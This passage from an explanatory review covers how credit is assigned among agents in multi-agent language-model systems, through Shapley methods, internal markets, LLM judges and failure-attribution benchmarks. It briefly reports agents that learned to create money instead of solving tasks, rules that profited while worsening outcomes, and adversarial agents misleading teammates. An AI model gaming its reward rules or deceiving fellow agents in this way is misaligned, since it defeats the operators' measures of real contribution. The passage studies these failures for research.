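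Even for training data, nobody has yet found an attribution method that works best for every task. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best on all three tasks, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the problem largely unsolved and argues that no single solution is possible because the people involved want different things from attribution.

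### Outputs that depend on earlier outputs

Training examples are usually fixed before training starts, but one agent's output can depend on another's. If the fund adds a checker that reads A's report and sends C a note repeating the lead, deleting only A's report may change nothing, because the note still contains the lead. A then gets no leave-one-out credit for discovering the lead. Rerunning the checker without A's report would remove the copied lead, but Jiang and colleagues point out that such reruns can also change other downstream messages and add noise.

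Similar problems arise in data markets, where some suppliers sell altered copies of other people's data. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a dataset consists of originals and one exact copy of each, Data Shapley gives half the credit to the copies. The paper's alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, groups contributions by what each one needed as input. It then calculates Shapley values within each group, with all earlier groups already present. A copy comes after its original, so it gets credit only for what it adds.

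The same rule applies to services such as checking labels. Suppose a dataset is worth 10 and an audit of its labels adds 4. Data Shapley also requires a value for the audit without any data. If that value is zero, the data gets 12 and the audit gets 2, whereas the asymmetric method gives them 10 and 4. The asymmetric method can also give identical data different values at different times. If a batch of data improves a model by 5 and a second, identical batch later improves it by 1, they get credits of 5 and 1. Ordinary Data Shapley would give each batch 3 if the second would have been worth 5 on its own.

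Zheng and colleagues tested the asymmetric method on 100 simulated markets. Data Shapley cut the original data's credit to half after one set of copies arrived and to a third after two. The asymmetric method left that credit unchanged and gave the copies nothing. Extra examples of a rare class improved the model, but Data Shapley gave them almost no credit. The asymmetric method credited them with the improvement.

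If C is held fixed, the fund could use this method to separate discovery from repetition. If B needed A's report to find its own evidence, A would get 90 and B 10. If A and B worked independently, they would be in the same group and get 50 each. But if C is also a player, it belongs in a later group and receives all 100, as it did under a fixed working order. Agents that reply to one another several times are harder to place in groups, so an operator would probably have to value each message separately.

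### Pricing data, models and prompts together

*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) extends Shapley valuation to chains in which people contribute different kinds of work. An AI-generated image may depend on people who supplied training pictures, developed a base model, fine-tuned it for a particular style, or wrote the prompt. AME, short for attribution, mapping and execution, calculates a credit for each contribution. It then links the credits to rights holders through licences on a blockchain and distributes the image's revenue automatically.

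The attribution method, MMShapley, calculates Shapley values separately for each stage of production. The outcome for a coalition is how closely the images it can produce resemble the final image, as measured by an image-comparison model. MMShapley then makes two adjustments:

- It reduces credit for earlier stages, multiplying it by about 0.90 for work one stage before the final image and 0.80 for work three stages before.
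- Even unrelated images receive some similarity score, so it almost eliminates what a contributor adds to small coalitions if that contributor's own work scores below 0.5.

Finally, it scales the credits so that they add up to 1.

Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to judge the contributions to two images. Across all 11 contributors, MMShapley's ranking correlated at 0.843 with the volunteers' ranking, compared with 0.722 for the ordinary Shapley value. The paper's main comparison reports these figures for the first image, but a later breakdown gives them for the second and puts the first at 0.828 and 0.790. One style was almost absent from the second image. The volunteers gave the model for that style 1% of the credit for its stage, MMShapley gave it 1.2%, and the ordinary Shapley value gave it 5%.

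This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the settings for both adjustments partly by how well the results matched human ratings of the same images. They would need new images and new raters to find out whether the settings work elsewhere. They also acknowledge that there is no objective standard for the right division, so the test measures agreement with people's intuitions. The payment system has run only on a test network and in simulations.

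Reducing credit with distance is hard to justify for a chain of agents. Shi and colleagues argue that information is lost at each stage, but a scout's lead can be decisive however many agents handle it before C trades. Their measure of the outcome, resemblance to the final image, also suits the fund poorly. It can show what shaped the image, but the credits would be the same if nobody bought the image. A similar measure would give A credit for shaping C's decision even if the trade lost money.

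## Letting agents pay one another

Most of the methods so far need somebody outside the chain to work out who contributed what, whether by rerunning it, training a critic or comparing outputs. A market could remove that need. If each agent has to buy the right to act from the agent before it, its profit can serve as its credit, and nobody has to understand the whole chain. C only has to know what A's lead is worth to C, and A only has to know what C will pay. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among its members, and that prices let them use it without anyone collecting it in one place.

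Suppose the fund auctions each turn, and this time one scout's lead is enough to earn the full 100. A outbids B for the first turn and pays 50 into the fund's own account. A finds the lead, C pays A 60 for the right to act on it, and C earns 100 from the trade.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 to the house | 60 from C | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60 to A | 100 from the outcome | 40 |

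At any turn t,

gain = reward at turn t + next winner's bid − own bid

Every bid except the first is a cost to one agent and income to another, so the agents' gains add up to the outcome minus the first bid. Here the agents gain 50 in total, and the house has the other 50.

These numbers didn't require running the chain without A. If A had sent a worthless report, C would have had no reason to buy it, and A would have lost its 50. But B gets nothing, whether it was useless or just as good as A and slightly outbid.

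Auctioning one turn at a time also prevents the scouts from working in parallel. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes splitting the work into separate goods, so that C could buy a report from each scout. But C can't value the reports separately. In the fund's original table, either report is worth 90 to C on its own, but only 10 if C already has the other. Finding prices for goods that substitute for or complement one another is often computationally intractable, and the proposal assumes that some method for finding them exists.

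### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

The first system of this kind was the bucket brigade, which the computer scientist John Holland (1985) designed for collections of simple rules that post messages to one another. Each rule has a strength, which works like a bank balance. When messages satisfy a rule's condition, the rule bids a fraction of its strength for the right to post its own message. If it wins, it pays the bid to its suppliers, the rules whose messages triggered it. For example, if a rule with a strength of 80 bids an eighth of its strength and wins, it drops to 70, and if it has two suppliers, each receives 5. A reward at the end of a chain strengthens the last rule, so that rule bids more next time and its suppliers become stronger too. Over many runs, the reward strengthens rules all the way back to the start of the chain.

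Baum and Durdanovic (2000) argue in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that Holland's systems never learned to link rules into long chains that solved interesting problems because they lacked clear ownership. Many rules could be active at once, and the active ones usually shared any reward, so a rule could profit from being active at the right moment even if it made the outcome worse. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber add in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's system could create money out of nothing. Schmidhuber's 1987 design had fixed this by conserving money, but its agents could still take money from one another.

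*Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes the Hayek machine, which is named after the economist and adds strict property rights. One agent at a time owns the whole "world", meaning the right to act on the problem and collect any reward. The highest bidder buys it from the previous owner, acts, and sells it in the next auction. An owner can keep the world by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself.

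Baum and Durdanovic argue that three conditions are enough to align the agents with the system: everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. Under these conditions, if the agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total that the system collects from the world. Agents that make bad trades lose their money to the others and disappear.

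They tested these conditions by running versions of the system that broke them. When the rules allowed agents to create money, the agents learned to do that instead of solving the problem. When money left the system too fast, the population ended up as essentially random agents. Another version picked the winner at random, with higher bids only improving the odds, so an owner could no longer refuse to sell. That version never solved problems with more than six blocks.

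The blocks came from a puzzle in which the agents must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks between three stacks. They are rewarded only for a complete copy. The intact machine solved almost all random problems with target stacks 200 blocks high. A neural network trained with a standard method managed stacks of eight, even though it had an easier version of the puzzle and a built-in count of the blocks already in place.

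These results have proved hard to reproduce. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of the machine, which typically stopped improving at stacks of five blocks. When they gave it five rules known to solve the puzzle, it reached 30 blocks within 1,000 problems. Letting those agents create copies of themselves slowed it down a lot, probably because newcomers always outbid the existing agents and disrupted a team that already worked.

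### An economy of language models

Economy of Minds rebuilds the Hayek machine with language models. All its agents use the same model, whose parameters never change, and they differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. The system works as follows:

1. Each agent has a wake-up condition, a prompt that asks the model whether this agent should act in the current situation. Only agents that get a yes can bid.
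2. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins the turn.
3. The winner acts and pays its bid to the previous winner, or to the house if it is the first. The agent that acts last collects the reward for the outcome.
4. Between tasks, agents periodically pay rent, so an agent that never wins slowly loses its money.
5. Agents that run out of money go bankrupt, and the system deletes them.
6. New agents replace them. Some are mutations of the richest agents, with slightly altered prompts, and others are corrected versions of agents that failed.

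A newcomer bids slightly more than the highest competing bid at its first auction, so it wins and gets at least one test. Its bid never changes afterwards. If C bids 60 and a rival enters at 61, the rival takes over C's turns until it goes bankrupt or another agent outbids it. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model choose the bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, but these fixed bids worked best.

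They tested the system on five kinds of task, giving each agent only part of what the task required, such as one tool or a very short answer limit:

| Task | Economy of Minds | Strongest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 57.0% (best run), 43.9% (mean) | 51.9%, one agent without restrictions |
| Financial research, accuracy | 60.0% | 50.0%, agents that debate |
| Scientific research, accuracy | 20.0% (best), 8.5% (mean) | 5.0% (best), 1.8% (mean), self-improving agents |
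| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one agent without restrictions |
| Data transfer, cost (lower is better) | 657 (best), 673 (mean) | 930, an evolutionary coding agent |

The mathematics agents scored 15.9% before training, so the economy improved them. But only its best run beat the single agent, and its average score was eight points lower. The financial test had 20 questions, so a ten-point lead is a difference of two questions.

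Removing parts of the system helps show where the improvement came from. In financial research, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without the auction. Without mutations of successful agents the average fell to 33.5%, and without replacements based on failed ones it fell to 26.0%. In mathematics, changing the rent or the size of the reward lowered the average by two to five points. Renewing the population therefore mattered much more than the auction. No test kept the auction and replaced the payments with another credit rule, so the results don't show how well the payments measure contribution.

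Qi and colleagues added an agent with every tool to the financial team. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while some of the specialists grew to between five and eight copies each.

### When a profit measures a contribution

Qi and colleagues prove that the payments amount to a recognised form of credit if the bids are accurate. One result uses the Bellman equation, a basic rule of reinforcement learning, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation, possibly discounted for delay. If the next winner pays, on average, exactly that later value, an agent's income is the Bellman value of its action. Subtracting the agent's own bid leaves the amount by which it improved the fund's prospects. If the fund's position really is worth 50 before A acts and 60 afterwards, A's gain of 10 is its contribution.

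The other result applies to workflows without loops. If each bid equals the value of what the remaining agents can still achieve, the payment to an agent matches its marginal contribution in the order in which the agents worked, apart from a baseline. The paper calls this "Shapley-like", but it doesn't average over other orders. The fixed working order discussed earlier gave the scouts nothing. Here they receive something, because the price of A's lead includes the value of what C can still do with it.

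Whether bids become accurate depends on competition. Agents that bid too much go bankrupt, and agents that bid too little lose their turns to newcomers that bid slightly more. Qi and colleagues prove that in a situation that keeps recurring, the highest surviving bid eventually falls short of the true value by no more than the margin by which newcomers outbid existing agents. The proof assumes that nearly ideal newcomers always have some chance of appearing and that payoffs are stable, which is unlikely while the other agents are still changing.

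Accurate prices also make it hard to infer credit from profits, because an agent that pays the full value of its turn earns nothing. In the example, a copy of C could offer A 99 for the lead and still make a profit. B could then offer almost as much for the first turn. With enough competition at both stages, A and C would earn almost nothing and the house would collect nearly all of the 100. The gains of 10 and 40 therefore depend on how many rivals each agent has as well as on what it contributed. The same is true of wealth, which builds up from past profits and determines which agents survive.

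Fixed bids cause a different error. C pays 60 whenever it wins, whether A's report is excellent or barely adequate. A better report raises A's income only if it activates a different agent that wins with a higher bid.

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that learn their bids instead. If winners pay what they bid, an agent without rivals learns to bid almost nothing. C has no rival in the fund, so A would receive almost nothing for its lead. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the runner-up's bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy when there is a single auction. In a chain, this rule can create money. If C bids 500 and the runner-up bids 60, C pays 60, but A receives 500 and learns to value its work far too highly. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

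Chang and colleagues give every agent a clone with the same abilities, so that the two highest bids are equal and the winner pays exactly what the previous agent receives. They prove that honest bidding is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. They don't prove that agents will learn to reach it, although in small simulated problems the cloned agents' bids came closest to the true values. An operator would also have to keep a spare copy of every agent, each earning no profit when the prices are right.

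### Passing back a share of the reward

In October 2026, several of the same researchers replaced fixed prices with shares. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, train the agents' models instead of rewriting their prompts. Each agent bids a share between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder acts. Once the task is over, that agent passes the promised share of its income to the agent that acted before it and keeps the rest as credit for training:

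value at turn t = reward at turn t + next bid × value at turn t + 1

credit at turn t = (1 − own bid) × value at turn t

Suppose three agents each pass back half of what they receive, and the outcome pays 100. The last agent keeps 50, the second keeps 25 and the first keeps 12.5. No agent came before the first, so the method discards the 12.5 it passes back.

Credit shrinks quickly as it passes back through a long chain. If the last of ten agents receives 100 and each agent passes back half of what it receives, the last keeps 50 and the first keeps 100 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1. If they all pass back 80%, the last keeps 20 and the first 2.7. A single later agent that passes back 20% instead of 80% cuts the credit of everyone before it to a quarter. An early agent's credit therefore depends on how much every later agent passes back, as well as on its own work. This method has an advantage over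 a fixed price, because a better report earns more if it leads to a better outcome.

The method teaches agents how to bid by rerunning part of the task, rather than relying on the market to teach them. It returns to a turn for which at least two agents competed, has the winner bid again until the runner-up wins, and runs the task to the end. Training then favours whichever bid led to the higher total reward. This is a counterfactual test, much like C3's reruns of messages, so even with a market, the method still needs to know what would have happened otherwise. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solution for actions that can't be undone, such as a trade in a real market.

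The main test was to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, with one agent gathering wood, one mining and one crafting. In 32 new worlds, the team's average reward was 41.5, compared with 20.3 for a single model trained with the same amount of computation. On 50 research questions, the team answered 21% correctly and the single model 9%.

When Xu and colleagues replaced the learned shares with random ones but still let bids decide who acted, the training reward fell from about 42 to 31. When the agents took turns and received ordinary discounted rewards, it was 15. The learned shares seem to carry useful information about credit, although letting agents compete for turns may have helped even more. Minecraft was a fairly easy test of passing credit back, because the agents earned rewards for many intermediate steps, such as mining a log or building a furnace.

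### Whether agents can price their own work

A market in which agents choose their own prices works only if they can judge their own abilities. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six language models to estimate their chance of solving each of 93 software problems and the number of tokens they would need. The models solved 75% to 81% of the problems, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. Only two forecast their own results better than someone who knew only the overall success rate. Gemini 3 Pro estimated that it would use about 1,800 tokens per problem and used about 56,000.

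Even moderate errors can keep a good agent out of the market. Fradkin and Krishnan simulated auctions with payments of up to $1 for success and a $2 penalty for failure. Ignoring computing costs, a bidder with success probability p breaks even at a payment of

2 × (1 − p) / p

GPT-5.2 estimated its chance of success at 63% on average. At that probability it would need to bid $1.16, more than the auction ever paid. Its actual success rate was 81%, which would have justified a bid of $0.48. It won only 5% of the auctions and earned less than a cent per problem, compared with 38.5 cents for a bidder that had perfect information about which problems it could solve.

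Fradkin and Krishnan also let the models bid for 50 real assignments and compared this market with a central router, a single model that chose which model did each job. The router's team solved 27 problems and the market's solved 23, partly because the overconfident Gemini won work that other models would have done better. The difference is within the noise, since an earlier run of the same market solved 29. Still, there is no sign that bidding revealed information that the router lacked.

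Giving models information about their past performance may help. The market solved 28 problems when each model received a summary of its past success rate and overconfidence before bidding. An operator could also make bidders risk money on their forecasts, as Numerai does. Newer models may predict their own success more accurately than these six. Economy of Minds avoids the problem by never asking agents for an estimate, but it needs enough repeated tasks for bankruptcies to correct the prices.

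Buyers have to judge quality too. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a labour market of 25 agents that hire one another for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. The buyer inspects the finished work and pays between half and all of the agreed price. Buyers recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but their payments for work in between were only weakly correlated with its quality (0.16). They also underpaid for 14% of the work that was objectively adequate. C would likewise have to judge A's report when paying for it, so a market may replace one central judge with many less reliable ones.

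Trade between agents made wealth more equal than when every agent did its own tasks. Liu and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent has the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything. It was 0.33 with trade and 0.42 without. Trade also produced 58% more value per completed task after subtracting computing costs.

These results depended on the market's rules. When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, they traded mostly within their own family, with no improvement in quality or wealth. An agent from another family could then earn less for equally good work. The market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest every six rounds. When Liu and colleagues removed three agents every three rounds instead, the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. Selecting agents by wealth can also favour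 cheap, useless answers, so an operator can't assume that harsher competition will leave better agents.

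## Judging contributions from the written record

A buyer in a market judges one piece of work at a time, while a reader who goes through the whole trace after the run sees every message and how the run ended. This reader is usually another language model, called a judge.

Judging takes little extra work because the trace already exists, and it doesn't require reruns, a critic or a way to restore an earlier state. The trace can also contain information that can't be inferred from the outcome. If both of the fund's scouts, A and B, send C the same lead, C would do equally well with either message, but the trace may show that A found the filing and B copied it from A's notes.

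When agents talk to one another, each coalition would have to hold its own conversation, so Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, consider Shapley values infeasible and use a judge. It reads the dialogue, sees which agents changed their answers after hearing from others, and estimates each one's contribution. The system then updates each agent's credibility:

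new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × team reward)

Here η sets the size of the update, and the reward lies between −1 and 1. If η is 0.1 and an agent has a credibility of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.6, its credibility rises to 0.53 after a complete success and falls to 0.47 after a complete failure. Credibility hardly changes for agents that contributed little. In teams where three of the five agents were trying to mislead the others, giving more weight to credible agents raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5%. With another model and task, accuracy fell by 7 points.

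### Naming the agent and the decisive step

Most research on judging traces is about failures. Failure attribution is the task of naming the agent responsible for a failed run and the step where it went wrong. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that this is hard because a mistake such as an invented fact can pass through several agents and cause further errors that hide where it began.

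*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of a decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones adjusted to fit. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. Suppose agent A misreads a filing at step 4, a checker approves the report at step 7, and agent C buys the shares at step 9. Correcting any of these would have prevented the loss, so the decisive error is A's.

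Taken literally, this convention would always blame the first mistake, because under the definition, correcting a mistake also corrects everything that follows. In practice, the people who labelled the runs looked for the most serious mistake, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be subjective.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams working on research questions. Software generated 126 of the teams, and their runs last at most ten steps. The other team is the hand-designed Magentic-One, whose 58 runs last up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, labelling the decisive errors. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

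The first tests, in 2025, had GPT-4o read the whole trace at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half that seemed to contain the error. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the faulty step. Reading the whole trace at once worked best for naming the agent, and going step by step usually worked best for naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, which makes naming the agent easier.

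Some of the difficulty came from how the researchers presented the task. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and added a reminder of the experts' instructions, which raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long runs from 6% to 24%.

Judgements that are unreliable for single runs can still be useful when combined across many runs. All three of the original methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. This may be all an operator needs to decide which agent to improve, provided that the judge's errors don't consistently favour one agent.

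### Dependency graphs, repeated runs and repairs

Two later approaches find the decisive step much more often. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) looks for actions that recur in failed runs. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of how the steps depend on one another.

| Method | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
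| GPT-4o, whole trace at once | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| statistics over repeated runs | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| dependency graph, best model for each column | 53.2% | 24.1% |

The 41.4% figure is not fully comparable, because that method groups similar actions and identifies a group rather than a single step. On the long runs, the graph method got at most 14 of 58 answers right. It used models from 2025, so current models may do better.

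To build the graph, a language model marks suspicious steps and draws a link from one step to a later one if the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and the earlier one was enough to bring it about. The method then proposes a decisive error and examines its neighbours in the graph. For this, a model writes a corrected version of the run and predicts the outcome if only the first i steps were corrected. The gain from correcting step i is

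gain(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

where S(i) measures how closely the predicted outcome matches the right answer. This is a marginal contribution in working order, applied to corrections instead of agents.

When no single correction is enough to fix the outcome, Wang and colleagues blame the step whose correction helps most, even if it isn't the earliest mistake. In one run, a team had to find the missing character in a short program. An agent fetched incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and another agent made up an answer at step 12. They chose step 12 because correcting either of the other steps would have helped only partly.

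The method requires the right answer, so it suits debugging on test tasks better than judging new work. It took about 300 seconds and 32,000 tokens per run, compared with 15 seconds and 6,000 tokens for reading the trace once. It also relies on a model's prediction of what a correction would have changed, which may not match what happens when somebody makes the correction.

Ge and colleagues avoid such guesses by running the failed task 20 more times. They borrow a technique from software debugging, where code that runs mostly in failed tests is suspect. A language model turns each trace into a list of actions, groups the equivalent ones, and gives each a score based on

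suspicion = ½ × (share of failed runs that contain the action + share of runs containing the action that failed)

Suppose that 14 of 21 runs fail, and that a vague search query appears in 12 failed runs and 2 successful ones. The query appears in 12 of the 14 failed runs, and 12 of the 14 runs containing it failed, so its suspicion score is 0.86. An opening plan that appears in every run scores almost as high, at 0.83, because it is present in all the failures. Ge and colleagues therefore adjust for repeated actions and for how active each agent is, which raises accuracy over the whole benchmark from 21% to 29%. A symptom can still look like a cause. For example, a closing message that the team found nothing would score 1 if it appeared in every failed run and no successful one. The main advantage of reading a trace is also lost with the reruns, since one attribution took 105 minutes on average.

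Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that attribution requires. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained on 2,500 labelled failures. Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, uses a lightweight model that writes no text. Zhu reports that it has better step accuracy than language-model judges and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. *ReCast* (2026) makes its predictions from a language model's internal representations of the steps.

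Finding the step and agent responsible for a failure is still difficult in long runs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many predictions for Magentic-One's runs were more than 30 steps away from the labelled step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method, which follows how errors spread, had better step accuracy than every other method compared on both parts of the benchmark, but was weaker at naming the agent in some of the longer runs.

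#### Testing a suspected cause

An operator who can restart the team partway through a run can test the judge's explanation. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, splits a failed run wherever the orchestrator made a new plan and asks a model for the likely fault in each part. It then edits the plan or an instruction at that point and runs the team from there three times. The explanation counts as validated if at least two of the three attempts succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit but made little or no further progress.

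In 234 such tests on web research tasks, the edits validated 49 explanations, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 tests were inconclusive, often because the agents had not followed the new instruction. In the conclusive tests, the judge's explanation was wrong almost as often as it was right. In one refuted case, the judge blamed the browsing agent for failing to find a file that the agent had already opened.

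Inconclusive tests can also reveal limits in an agent's tools. In one test, the browsing agent could not jump to the end of a page because it had no tool for that. After the researchers added that tool and improved PDF handling, the same kind of edit solved three previously inconclusive cases.

A successful repair shows that the edit was enough to save the run, but not that the edited step was at fault. For example, telling C to check the filing directly might prevent a bad trade even though it was A that misread the filing.

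### One failure with several causes

Ma and colleagues found that different edits could often rescue the same run, which casts doubt on the idea of a single decisive step. They also reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those runs, the agents tried several approaches and made different mistakes in each. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

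*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement among experts. Three experts independently read 289 runs and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. An expert who expects a team to search the web first may count starting with code as a mistake, while another may consider it reasonable.

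In and colleagues report a set of causes, ranked by how many experts marked each one. A model acting as judge can produce its own ranking by reading the trace several times and counting how often it names each step. They compare the two rankings with a score that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Combining different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, with scores of up to 0.82 on short runs and 0.50 on long ones.

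In and colleagues conclude that the earlier benchmarks, rather than the models, caused the poor results. This is only partly convincing, because a score of 0.44 still leaves a large gap on long runs, and this measure gives partial credit where the older one gave none. Some of the disagreement may also reflect oversights, because these experts didn't discuss their answers as the Who&When experts did.

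A ranked set helps a developer make repairs, starting at the top and working down, but it doesn't assign credit. The number of experts who mark a step reflects how confident people are that it was wrong, which can differ from how much it mattered. If correcting any one of the mistakes by A, the checker and C would have prevented the loss, the Shapley value assigns each a third of the blame, even if only one expert noticed the checker's mistake.

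### Credit for successes as well as failures

The judge also has to assign credit when a run succeeds. A judge that sees only one run needs a standard for good work on that task. *CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) makes this easier by having the judge compare several runs of the same query. Suppose the fund earns 90 in one run and nothing in another. If A's reports were equally good in both runs but C ignored the report in the second, the judge can lower C's credit without lowering A's.

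CANTANTE uses these comparisons to improve the agents' prompts. With four agents and nine candidate prompts for each, there are 6,561 possible teams, but the method runs only nine, using each candidate once. The judge usually sees three runs at a time, with each agent's final output and the team's score, and gives every agent a credit between −1 and +1. These credits, averaged over many queries, guide the next round of prompts. If all the runs score the same, the judge can still compare the agents' work, whereas a method based only on scores would have no differences to use.

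| Accuracy, average of three repeats | Original prompts | Best competing method | CANTANTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| programming | 5.5% | 23.0% | 41.9% |
| school mathematics | 59.2% | 69.8% | 82.3% |
| questions that need several sources | 9.7% | 14.2% | 11.9% |

To measure how much the judge contributed, Zehle replaced it with a rule that gave every agent the team's score. In one repeat of the mathematics test, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 70.6% after the same number of rounds. With the same total budget, which allowed more rounds because there was no judge, it fell only to 79.6%, a 4.4-point drop that is about as large as the usual variation between repeats. Comparing runs in pairs instead of threes reduced accuracy to 29.6%, probably because so much differs between two runs that the judge can't identify which change mattered.

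The order of messages may also affect credit. Three agents in the mathematics team did identical work, but the first agent's credit had almost no correlation with the team's score, while the third's had the strongest. Zehle suggests that the synthesiser gave more weight to the solutions it read last. If so, the third agent had more influence only because of its position, and replacing the first agent would not help.

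#### Calculating shares from the trace

Semantic cooperative games, Jiang and colleagues' method for calculating Shapley values from a single trace, use a language model judge for a narrower task. The method traces each scored part of the final output back to its sources, and at each step the judge classifies the content as new, repeated from an earlier message, or derived from earlier messages. The links between content and its sources form a graph.

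The method then removes redundant sets, which separates introducing an idea from repeating it. Suppose agent B finds some evidence, C rewords it, and E writes the answer from B's original message. Based on the graph, B and E may appear sufficient, and so may B, C and E. The method drops the larger set because C isn't needed, so B and E each get half the credit and C gets none.

In the fund, the graph might show that 90 of the profit needs "(A and C) or (B and C)" and the other 10 needs all three agents. The method would then give the ordinary Shapley values. If the model fails to detect that either scout would have been enough, it treats all three agents as necessary and gives them 33.3 each.

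Jiang and colleagues found this error, a missed alternative, among their least accurate cases. In other cases, the method reversed the sign of items that lowered the team's score, or penalised agents unequally when they had broken a rule together. Ambiguous scoring criteria caused further errors.

Even with these errors, the structure made the credits more accurate. On 50 medical questions, their total distance from the exact Shapley values was 6.6, compared with 12.9 when a judge assigned credit directly using about the same number of model calls. Leave-one-out credit needed four times as many calls and had a distance of 15.1. The agents worked independently on separate parts of each question, which is the simplest case for this method.

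The researchers also tested 160 of the links in their graphs by replaying an agent without the content that supposedly supported its output. The output's content appeared in 96% of replays with the original context and in 2% after they removed the support. Rewording the context without removing anything made no difference. This suggests most of the links are real, but the test can't reveal links that the model missed.

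The method requires an outcome with separately scored parts. Graders can score a medical answer item by item against a checklist, but a trading profit is a single number, so somebody would have to decide which parts of C's decision produced it.

The graph also depends on which model reads the trace. When Jiang and colleagues replaced that model with four others in turn, the overlap between the old and new links ranged from 6% to 55%. The agents' rankings changed much less, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, although the amount of credit each agent received still varied. An operator can therefore rely on the ranking more than on the exact shares.

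## What it means to take an agent out

In the fund's table, the outcome without synthesiser C is 0 because no other agent does C's job. But if the fund lost C, it would probably run a cheaper model in its place. If that model earned 97 with the same two scouts, C's leave-one-out credit would be 3 instead of 100. To decide which agent's prompt to improve, the fund would need a different number, the amount a better prompt for C would add, which might be 15.

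Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, measured how much such choices change the credit that agents receive. In simplified form, they define an agent's score as

score of agent i = Σ w(S) × [ v(S and i changed) − v(S changed) ]

where S is a set of other agents, v is the average outcome once the agents in the brackets have changed, and w(S) is the weight on that set. Anyone using the formula has to choose what an agent changes into, how to weight the sets, and which outcome to measure. For leave-one-out credit, S is always empty, so the score is the outcome with only agent i changed minus the outcome of the original team. A positive score means that the change helps. An agent that the team needs therefore gets a negative score for removal, and its leave-one-out credit is the same number with the opposite sign.

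The researchers compared four changes:

- Removal: the team runs without the agent.
- Imagined removal: a judge reads the full team's trace and predicts whether the others would have succeeded alone.
- Replacement: another model, GPT-OSS-120B, takes over the agent's role, prompt and tools.
- Prompt improvement: the agent keeps its model but gets a prompt that an automatic optimiser has rewritten.

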